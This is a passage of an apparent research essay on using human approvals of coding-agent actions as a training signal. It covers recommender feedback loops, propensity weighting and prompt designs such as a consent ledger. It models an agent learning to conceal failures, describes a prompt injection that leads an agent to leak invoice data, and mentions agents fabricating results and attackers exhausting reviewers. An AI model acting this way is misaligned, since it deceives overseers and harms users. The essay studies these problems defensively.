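| 5 | 52.5% | 78.4% |

Each round multiplies the odds of concealment by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. After five rounds the odds are almost ten times as high, and the agent conceals slightly more than half of its failures. The odds rise because people approve what looks like success more often than what looks like failure, even though nobody prefers concealment as such.

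The usual penalty for moving away from the starting point would limit this. In Liu and colleagues' version, training maximises the average reward minus τ times a measure of how far the model has moved. If a concealed failure earns d more reward than an honest report, the best model multiplies the original odds of concealment by e^(d/τ). With a reward equal to the approval rate, d is 0.35. A τ of 0.5 would limit concealment to about 18 percent, while a τ of 0.15 would allow about 53 percent. A larger τ makes the increase in concealment smaller but cannot eliminate it, because the factor is always above 1. The same penalty holds back improvements that the developer wants.

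The developer might see only the last column of the table, where approval rises steadily. An agent learning to write clearer failure reports could produce the same numbers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this point for automated checkers, such as software tests, that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. The complete training record, including every output and verdict, is statistically the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so more data from the same checker cannot show which is true. In their experiments, independent checks on some of the accepted answers provided this information, which allowed training to reduce errors while increasing correct answers.

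In the example with failure reports, concealment would begin to decline only if independent checks exposed more than 37 percent of the concealed failures and turned those approvals into refusals. The developer could also try to raise the approval rate for honest failure reports. If people approved them 80 percent of the time instead of 60, five rounds would raise concealment from 10 percent to about 21 percent.

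## Feedback loops when the agent chooses what people are asked

An agent influences which questions people answer as well as how it reports its work, though the example of the concealed failures assumed that it changes only the reporting. The model picks the command and describes it, and the order of its work determines when the prompt appears. The software around the model highlights one answer and may suggest a standing rule. A system that learns from the resulting clicks therefore learns partly from its own earlier choices.

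Recommender systems, which select the videos, posts or search results a person sees, have the same problem, and researchers have studied it for two decades. Some of the evidence comes from simulations, which can follow a loop for thousands of steps but depend on assumptions about how people behave. Experiments with real users avoid many of those assumptions, but *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that they tend to be short and depend on what platforms allow.

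### Clicks on the first result

People click on the first result of a web search far more often than on the second. The first result may be better, or people may trust the search engine's order. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) separated these explanations by tracking students' eyes while they answered ten questions with Google. In the second phase, software secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. Judges separately ranked the results by how promising they looked.

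Students in the first phase had looked at the top two results about equally often. The table shows what students in the second phase clicked, leaving out cases where they clicked both results or neither.

| Order of results | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's own | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
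| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Students almost always chose the first result when it was better, and they still chose it in 15 of 24 cases when the second was better. Only 16 students provided usable eye-tracking data in this phase, so the exact shares are rough, but position clearly affected the clicks. Students also clicked less relevant results when the order of the whole page was reversed, so a click also depends on the quality of the alternatives.

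Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks are a poor measure of whether a result is good but a reasonable way to compare results. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks the third probably preferred the third. In the first phase, such comparisons matched a judge's preference 81 percent of the time, while two judges agreed 89.5 percent of the time. Comparisons that confirm the existing order deserve less trust. If someone always clicked the first result without reading any, the inference that it was better than the second would still be right 62.4 percent of the time, because Google's order was usually sensible.

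Approving the highlighted answer is like clicking the first search result. A programmer who presses Enter without reading will usually be right, because most of the agent's proposals are acceptable. A programmer who chooses another answer, to refuse or edit the command, has at least considered an alternative. But most prompts show only one command, so they don't provide the comparisons that made search clicks useful.

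### Training on data that the system shaped

A recommender that retrains on its users' clicks can treat the effects of its earlier recommendations as preferences. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, so they knew how much each user would benefit from each item. They compared recommenders that trained once with ones that retrained at every step on all the clicks so far. They also simulated an ideal recommender that was given everyone's tastes.

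After a single round of training, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level under the ideal recommender. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made similar users' choices more alike than the ideal one did, without a corresponding increase in benefit. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had converged the most.

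Tests on logged clicks may miss this problem because they favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the logs. Tests on a coding agent's approval log have the same weakness. If a developer tests a new model on old approvals, a model that proposes much the same commands as its predecessor will score well, while one that found a better method will have no approvals to match.

The users in that simulation had fixed tastes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when recommendations also change people's interests. The simulated user saw five of 100 items at each step, and their interest in an item rose or fell depending on whether they clicked on it. Over 5,000 steps, four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure, and the exception was again the one that chose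 at random.

The narrowing was quick even when the recommender had perfect knowledge of the user's current interests. Adding a little random noise to its choices sped up the narrowing, because chance exposures uncovered items that reinforced themselves even more strongly. Larger amounts of noise slowed it. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to add new items steadily. The simulation assumes that interests reinforce themselves, so it shows how such a loop would behave but not how common it is.

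*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a campaign to reduce late-night viewing on a large Chinese short-video platform. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen treatment group until each person had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 users from that group with 100,000 from the control group.

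Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign and overall use by 2.18 percent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had rarely shown celebrity content to some people who wanted more of it, so it had collected little evidence that they would watch it. The campaign produced that evidence, and the recommender then began to show them more celebrity content.

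The platform assigned users at random, so the increase is well supported. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from patterns in what people later saw and watched. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only about 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a brief change in what people see can alter a recommender's behaviour for much longer.

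For a coding agent, the equivalent of the missing celebrity videos is an action it never proposes. An agent that always deletes old files, without ever offering to move them to a backup drive, collects no approvals or refusals for the backup, so its log can't show whether people would have preferred a backup.

### What people click and what they say they want

Clicks could be misleading even if a recommender showed people everything. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. Such users can spend a long time on a platform and get very little from it. A platform can also keep making changes that increase engagement until users abruptly quit. In the model, some content changes that increase engagement make users better off and others make them worse off,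 so a platform that measures only engagement cannot assume that an increase is good for users.

People could reach a similar breaking point with approval prompts, clicking through hundreds of them and then switching to a mode that has none. A developer who counted approvals would see no problem until the switch.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what people said they wanted on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these, without being told which set it came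 from.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its selection of political tweets less, by 0.18. The tweets it selected also expressed considerably more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. The users in this study came from a crowdworking site and judged their tweets in a survey, so the results may not hold for ordinary browsing.

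On average, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, but the result was the opposite for political tweets. Approvals could be misleading in the same way. They might reflect people's wishes well for routine commands, which make up most of the log, but badly for the few commands that could do serious damage.

The type of click also matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of each of 715 X users with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.302), but the posts that the algorithm promoted tended slightly to go against them (correlation −0.150).

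Likes and reposts usually matched people's values, but replies matched them much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. X has given predicted replies up to 27 times as much weight as predicted likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to and then receive more of them. They have not tested whether replies cause this, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. For agents, this is a reason to log approvals, edits and typed instructions separately instead of counting them all as signs of a satisfied user.

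### Making people easier to satisfy

A recommender can get more clicks by finding better items or by changing what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two recommenders using simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. One recommender aimed only for engagement at the current step, while the other was trained by reinforcement learning to increase engagement over a series of steps. The researchers measured engagement, then scored the same choices by the users' initial preferences.

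| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-term recommender got more engagement by shifting users towards preferences that made them more predictable and easier to serve. Its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. Penalizing such shifts largely solved the problem but reduced engagement. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less. The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender could benefit from changing its users, and acknowledge that not every real setting will allow this.

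Evidence that real recommenders change people's views is mixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on which party they identified with or on hostility between the parties.

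Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change in views. Gauthier and colleagues found that people had followed accounts promoted by the algorithm and kept following them afterwards. This may help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which also replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, found no political effects. Similarly, if a badly designed prompt leads someone to click "don't ask again", that standing rule remains after the company improves the prompt.

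Other experiments have found weaker effects. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, people chose videos on a YouTube-like site where the recommendations were either slanted (three of every four took the same side as the last video) or balanced (two of every four did). The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the study cannot rule out slower changes. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of this field, finds more evidence that recommenders narrow what people see than that they cut people off from other views entirely.

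Approval prompts would probably change people's attention rather than their politics. An agent trained only to win the next approval gains nothing from changing the user, but one trained to win as many approvals as possible over a session would gain from anything early on that made later approvals more likely, such as a long run of harmless questions. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands more often after many prompts, so training could favour agents that leave doubtful commands until late, even without any intention to wear people down. This is an inference from the simulation and the testers' behaviour, and researchers have not observed it in a coding agent.

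### Four rounds with a coding agent

An invented example shows how these problems combine. A coding agent often needs to free up disk space. It can delete a project's `build` folder, which normally contains only files the software can recreate, or move it to a backup drive. In the first round, the agent proposes each method 100 times. People approve 98 of the deletions and 94 of the backups, which are slower.

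The system then stops asking about any action that people have approved at least 95 percent of the time, and the agent uses whichever method has the higher approval rate. From the second round on, the agent therefore only makes deletions, and it makes them without asking. In the third round, the team starts storing the only copies of some reports in the `build` folder, so 40 of every 100 deletions destroy something people wanted.

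| Round | Deletions people were asked about | Refusals | Unacceptable deletions | Recorded acceptance of deletions | Backups proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 98.0% | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 99.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 99.3% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 99.5% | 0 |

The recorded acceptance rate counts every deletion that ran without a prompt as accepted, so it rises while the deletions become much more harmful. Counting only the answers people actually gave would keep the rate at 98 percent, which is more accurate but just as out of date. The next model, if trained on either version of the record, would learn that deletion was the better method.

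Even inattentive reviewers could have broken this loop. If people approved 98 percent of acceptable deletions and 86.4 percent of unacceptable ones, as in the earlier calculations, 100 prompts in the third round would have produced about seven refusals instead of two. The approval rate for those deletions would have dropped to about 93 percent, below the 94 percent for backups, and a system that used recent answers would have switched methods.

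Real systems can get evidence in other ways. Someone who loses a report will probably complain, a user watching the agent may interrupt it, and Hedwig's learned check-ins also respond to failed tests. But people may not connect a missing report with a deletion weeks earlier, and the permission log contains nothing to help them.

Training could widen this gap if it favoured behaviour that avoids a penalty, as with Composer's clarifying questions. For example, the agent might learn to choose actions that existing rules already allow.

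### Weighting answers by the chance of a prompt

When a system asks about some actions more often than others, the usual correction is inverse propensity weighting. It weights each answer by 1/P(shown), where P(shown) is the probability that the system would ask about that action. If the system had a one-in-ten chance of asking about an action, the answer counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar actions that ran without a prompt.

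Suppose the system in the example still asked about every non-deletion command and a random tenth of deletions, and that in one week the agent made 1,000 deletions and ran 100 other commands.

| Action | Number taken | P(shown) | Prompts | Refusals | Weight | Weighted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| Other commands | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
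| Total | 1,100 | | 200 | 9 | | 72 |

The raw refusal rate is 9 out of 200, or 4.5 percent. The weighted estimate is 72 out of 1,100, or about 6.5 percent, the rate the developer could expect if people had answered a prompt for every action. The raw rate is too low because deletions make up most of the agent's actions but only half of the prompts.

Chaney and colleagues briefly tested weighting on their simulated recommenders and found that, with repeated training, it could increase the benefit to users and reduce the excess similarity in their choices. They also advise companies to log what the recommender was doing when it collected each click, because nobody can calculate the weights later without that record.

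The method fails when P(shown) is zero. An action that the agent never proposes, or that a standing rule always allows, produces no answers to weight. Most permission rules either always trigger a prompt or never do, so P(shown) is zero for every action in the second group. A developer can estimate what people would say by assuming that the missing actions resemble others, but can't confirm that assumption from the clicks.

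Very small probabilities of asking also make the estimate imprecise. In the example, the estimate of 70 refused deletions has a standard error of about 26. If the system asked about one deletion in 100, the standard error would be about 84, which is larger than the estimate. In a typical week, the developer would see either no refusals or one refusal that counted as 100.

Weighting also can't make people answer more carefully. It estimates how often they would refuse if the system asked about everything. In this example, they would refuse about 7 percent of deletions, although 40 percent are unacceptable.

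### The cost of exploring with real actions

Random exploration makes P(shown) greater than zero, and recommender systems can often use it without doing much harm. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment, with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix randomly changed which kinds of films and series it recommended. Someone who received a poor suggestion could ignore it and choose something else.

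A coding agent can explore without doing anything new by asking people about a random sample of the actions it would have taken anyway. In the example with 1,000 deletions, the extra 100 prompts would take about eight minutes at five seconds each, and they would add to people's fatigue.

Proposing actions that the agent would otherwise avoid can do much more harm. If an agent proposed 100 real dangerous commands to learn which ones people refuse, and people responded as Anthropic's testers did to fake ones, about 86 would run. An agent could reasonably try an unfamiliar but harmless method, such as the backup, but it would first need some way other than the clicks to know that the method was harmless.

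### How a prompt differs from a feed

People reject far more in a feed than in a series of approval prompts. A typical user of the platform that Luo and colleagues studied receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. The other 280 give the recommender plenty of evidence of what the user doesn't want. Claude Code users refuse only 3 percent of permission prompts, and a prompt with two buttons reveals little about what they would have preferred.

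Some parts of the loop are weaker for agents because the user has a task. A video recommender can drift towards anything that holds a viewer's attention, while a coding agent has to propose steps that plausibly help with the user's request. The user can also ask for something the agent never suggested, such as "make a backup first". People whose own files are at risk have a reason to be careful, and they may notice any damage afterwards.

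Recommender systems routinely retrain on clicks, whereas many agent products use approvals only to decide whether an action can go ahead. Even so, answers are often missing, because nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users have standing rules for shell commands and aren't asked about the commands those rules cover. That figure doesn't measure whether the rules allow actions that their owners would now refuse.

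There is little direct evidence of the full loop in deployed agents. The recommender studies show that its parts can occur, and Composer shows that training can change how often an agent asks before acting. Neither shows approvals steadily narrowing what a coding agent proposes. A company could test part of the loop by still asking people about a small random share of the actions that standing rules allow, then comparing their answers with the rules.

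## Prompt designs that make approvals more informative

Asking people about a sample of the actions that standing rules allow would fill gaps in an approval log, but the prompt would limit how informative each answer could be.

### Harmless steps that add up to a violation

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this a cumulative authorization failure, and they designed a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger to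 expose it.

Software outside the agent records every tool call and tracks which files each new file came from. If the agent writes a file after reading three others, the new file inherits the history of all three, whether or not the agent copied anything from them. Before a consequential step, the prompt quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. It then states the combined effect in plain words, for example that this step would send the auditor an attachment containing data from the raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The prompt leaves the reviewer to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

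The researchers tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four prompts to approve or refuse 12 actions, six of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total.

| Prompt | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
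| Exact action | Also the tool's exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Log | Also the user's restriction and all earlier events in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Volunteers approved 37 fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, and adding information accounts for 27 of those. The other ten are the difference between the log and the ledger, which contain the same facts. After statistical adjustment, this difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Organising the facts probably helped, but the study is too small to rule out that it had no effect.

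The ledger seemed most useful in workflows of 12 steps, where volunteers approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt, perhaps because a single statement is too short to explain a long chain.

### What an approval is worth under each prompt

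Hossain and colleagues do not report likelihood ratios, but a reader can calculate them from the counts above. For refusals, the table shows the rate at which people refused unsafe requests divided by the rate at which they refused legitimate ones.

| Prompt | Likelihood ratio of an approval | A 50 percent prior after one approval | Likelihood ratio of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.7 | 63% | 5.4 |
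| Exact action | 2.1 | 68% | 5.7 |
| Log | 2.7 | 73% | 5.4 |
| Ledger | 3.6 | 78% | 5.4 |

Approvals were about twice as informative with the richest prompt as with the barest, while refusals were strong evidence with every prompt. If this pattern holds elsewhere, better prompts would mainly make approvals more informative. A learner needs that improvement because approvals make up almost the whole log.

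The pattern also suggests that volunteers got better at telling the requests apart and not just more suspicious. If people using the conventional prompt had refused extra requests at random until unsafe approvals fell to 24.2 percent, the ratio for an approval would have stayed at 1.7 and the ratio for a refusal would have dropped to about 1.3.

These ratios are rough. If all the decisions were independent, the 95 percent range for an approval would be about 2.1 to 3.5 with the log and 2.6 to 4.9 with the ledger, but each volunteer made 12 decisions, so the true ranges are wider. The ratio for refusals could easily have stayed steady by chance, since volunteers refused only ten legitimate requests with the conventional prompt and 17 with the ledger.

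Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. They caught 45 percent of the unsafe requests even with a conventional prompt that hid much of the danger. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session and caught 13.6 percent of them, although the danger was meant to be obvious. Rarity probably explains part of this gap, but the testers were also in the middle of a coding task, while the volunteers had no other work. A ratio of 3.6 is therefore likely to be optimistic for a programmer who sees one bad command a month. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the share of unsafe requests in future studies.

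### The cost in time and refused work

At the median times in the study, answering 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt, 55 with the ledger and 64 with the log. Adding facts therefore made prompts slower to answer, but organising them reduced the delay. Volunteers also found the richer prompts harder. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 27 with the conventional prompt and 43 with the ledger.

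The other drawback is that people refuse more legitimate work. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, five of them unacceptable, people who answered as the volunteers did would refuse one or two more of the unacceptable requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. They would also refuse about 58 more acceptable ones, and the reading would take nearly five hours longer. This could be well worth it if one of the five would delete a production database, but it makes little sense for routine test runs.

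Software can also use the ledger's records to block actions without involving a person. Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models as agents on tasks that contained attacks. When the software approved everything, the agents carried out unsafe effects in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When it blocked any action that the monitor flagged or could not assess, the numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The method depends on complete records. When the researchers removed some, the agents completed only 77 percent of the harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should handle the clear cases, refer the uncertain ones to people, and state what evidence is missing, but they have not tested that arrangement with reviewers.

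Reviewers who rely on a summary also have to trust that it is accurate. In a separate check of 120 violations, the monitor missed seven and could not assess another six. The volunteers saw only accurate summaries, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

### Displays that raise confidence more than accuracy

Other research gives some reason to worry about that. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

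In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate, and only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the basket contained two.

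In the second study, which compared three kinds of summary, people recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But people's explanations also suggest that the kind of summary mattered, because several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

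In the last study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. People found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, and overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, a difference of two decisions out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

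However, people were more confident when they accepted wrong answers with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. A developer who gave confident approvals more weight in training would have been worse off with the new display. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement could have a tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids this particular problem by recording what the agent did instead of what it reported.

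Effort is also an unreliable guide. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents on tasks that included silent defects, which cause no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A record that a reviewer opened the evidence before clicking "approve" therefore shows that they paid attention, but not that they checked the right thing.

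### When to ask

Many browser and desktop agents run a task from start to finish and leave the person to check the result. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues found that seven of eight participants disliked this. If the result was wrong, they had to search the whole history for the first mistake, correct it and wait while the agent repeated everything after it.

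An extra check costs a little time on every task but limits how much work the agent has to repeat. If each step succeeds with probability p, and every step after a mistake has to be done again, the average number of steps to repeat after a run of n steps is

n − p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p)

For ten steps at 90 percent reliability, this comes to about 4.1 steps. An additional check halfway reduces it to about 2.6, assuming people notice every mistake and the repeated steps succeed. At 99 percent reliability, the extra check saves only about a quarter of a step, which hardly justifies an interruption. Zhou and colleagues' full model also includes the time people need to confirm, find and correct errors, and sets the checkpoints to minimise the total expected time.

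In a test with 48 people who supervised simulated agents at online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, the schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, from 265 to 229 seconds. 81 percent of participants preferred it. Most of the benefit came when the agent made its mistake early. Tasks with scheduled checks were about 29 percent faster in those cases, but 4.5 percent slower when the mistake came late. Each confirmation also took 38 percent less time on average, because people had only the most recent steps to consider.

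The experiment measured speed and preference, not whether people approved fewer unsafe actions. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants again had good reason to look for one. The model also applies only to mistakes the agent can repair by repeating steps, not to a sent email or a deleted file. Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent, but did not include them in the experiment.

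### Approving plans instead of steps

Another option is to ask for approval only once, for the plan. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans, but that rate doesn't show whether they reject the ones they should.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. One group could edit the assistant's plan, one could correct its actions during execution, one could do both and one could do neither. Being able to edit the plan did not make people better at judging whether to trust it. The plans for the three riskier tasks were flawed but looked plausible, and most people in each group trusted them.

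Editing had mixed effects on the plans. It improved one flawed plan, which had combined two actions in one step, causing the assistant to leave one out. Of the people who could edit that plan, 10 to 13 percent got the right result, compared with none of those who couldn't. But editing also made good plans worse. Three plans that started with a perfect quality score of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing.

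A good plan could still fail in execution. In one travel task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3 to 6 percent of people got the right result when they could not intervene during execution, compared with 22 to 23 percent when they could. Approval of a plan is therefore poor evidence about the individual actions that follow. Today's agents write better plans and follow them more reliably than the assistant in this experiment, so such failures should be less common. But the remaining flaws are harder for a reviewer to spot when the plan is more plausible.

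An agent may also have to change an approved plan when it meets an obstacle. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a review step that checks whether such a change needs validation, disclosure or fresh approval from the user. In trials on five research tasks, Codex disclosed the important issues only with the added reviews. The trials were a demonstration on selected cases and did not test whether the disclosures help people make better decisions.

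### Proposals that still need a test on reviewers

Permission prompts rarely show whether the user can undo an action. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts show this and explain how to recover, and that irreversible actions carry a stronger warning or require a second confirmation. In the earlier example of the `build` folder, a prompt could warn that some of the reports exist nowhere else. Practitioners already consider reversibility. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable, and 69.2 percent of survey respondents said they were less likely to allow an agent to delete files.

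*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests using reversibility to decide which actions need a prompt. Fixed rules would block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person would be asked to approve only the rest. The sorting would have to be accurate, since one wrong label could allow an irreversible deletion.

Showing whether an action can be undone could make approvals safer but less informative. Someone who reads that an action is easy to undo may approve it just to see what happens. That is sensible, but an agent learning from the approval should not conclude that the person found the action acceptable. The log would need to record the reversibility label along with the approval.

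Salerno and colleagues' proposal to separate refusing one action from refusing a whole approach is also untested. Some users seem to want more than two buttons, since four of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for a way to suggest an alternative. More options would also help explain refusals like the 17 legitimate requests that volunteers refused with the ledger, because some volunteers may have seen a danger that wasn't there and others may have wanted a small change. Changing a prompt's appearance, which slowed habituation among the students in the app-store experiment, could also be tested on agents' users.

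### Asking less often

Richer prompts take time to read, so they are practical only if there are fewer of them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval during a task, and that rewriting one part of a program can trigger dozens of prompts. The common ways to reduce the number of prompts all have drawbacks. An "always allow" option quietly widens what the agent can do, and a sandbox restricts the work it can take on. Anthropic adds that sandboxes need a lot of upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability.

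Wang and colleagues favor matching the number of prompts to each action's risk, but in April 2026 they found no product that did so. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, comes close, although its reviewer rarely refers a decision to the user. Hedwig also adjusts how often it prompts the user, but Shukla and colleagues have tested it only with simulated developers.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so asking a tired reviewer to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

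Suppose a session contains 100 actions, one of them dangerous, and a person catches danger at the rates from Anthropic's experiment, which were 17 percent in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that. If the agent asks about every action, the person has an 11 percent chance of stopping the dangerous one. If software instead selects the 20 actions it rates riskiest, and the dangerous one is among them 90 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 15 percent. At the median times from the ledger study, reviewing all 20 as ledgers would take 11 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for 100 conventional prompts.

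The gain depends on how often the software includes the dangerous action. If it did so only 60 percent of the time, the chance of stopping that action would be about 10 percent, slightly worse than asking about everything. Fewer prompts also don't guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts were more likely to approve overreach when prompted, though a single simulated day is too short to show much relief from fatigue. A better test would follow programmers for several weeks, give some of them a few detailed prompts and others many short ones, and plant an occasional dangerous command in both groups' prompts.

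## Ways of learning that allow for careless approvals

Better prompts improve people's answers, but some answers will still be careless. The harm a careless click does depends on how the developer uses it.

### Keeping permission separate from training

The simplest precaution is to treat an approval as permission for one action only. When a programmer approves `npm test`, the software runs the command and records who allowed it. The agent's developer does not store the approval as a preference or use it as a reward unless other evidence supports that.

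The developer needs to keep a permission record and a training record for each approval. The permission record needs only the exact command, who allowed it and how long the permission lasts. The training record also needs what the prompt displayed, which answers it offered, how many prompts came before it and how long the person took to answer. The developer leaves the training record's good or bad label blank until there is better evidence than the click.

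Claude Code's auto mode already separates permissions of different breadth. According to Anthropic's *auto mode config*, a user who disagrees with a block by the automatic reviewer can approve just that action, add a destination Claude needs throughout a task to a list of trusted places, or write an allow rule. The user has to choose the broader permissions deliberately, because the software doesn't infer them from a single exception.

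Keeping approvals out of training loses little information, because a single hurried approval is weak evidence. Discarding refusals would lose more, so a developer can instead use them to find cases worth having an expert review. Anthropic did something similar when it built a test set partly from actions its employees had refused.

### Weighting clicks by the quality of the review

A developer who wants to learn from approvals can give more weight to the careful ones. A natural weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because independent ratios multiply and so their logarithms add. At the rates used earlier, the ratio is 1.18 for an approval early in a session and 1.03 for one after 50 prompts. The logarithms are about 0.17 and 0.03, so an early approval should count roughly five times as much as a late one. Other products would need their own figures.

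Response time can rule out a careful review more reliably than it can confirm one. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word prompt takes about ten seconds to read, so someone who approves it in one second has not read all of it, although an expert may not need to read it all.

Giving slow approvals more weight could also favour an agent that writes long descriptions, since those take longer to read. A developer could reduce this effect by comparing each response time with the usual time for a prompt of that length.

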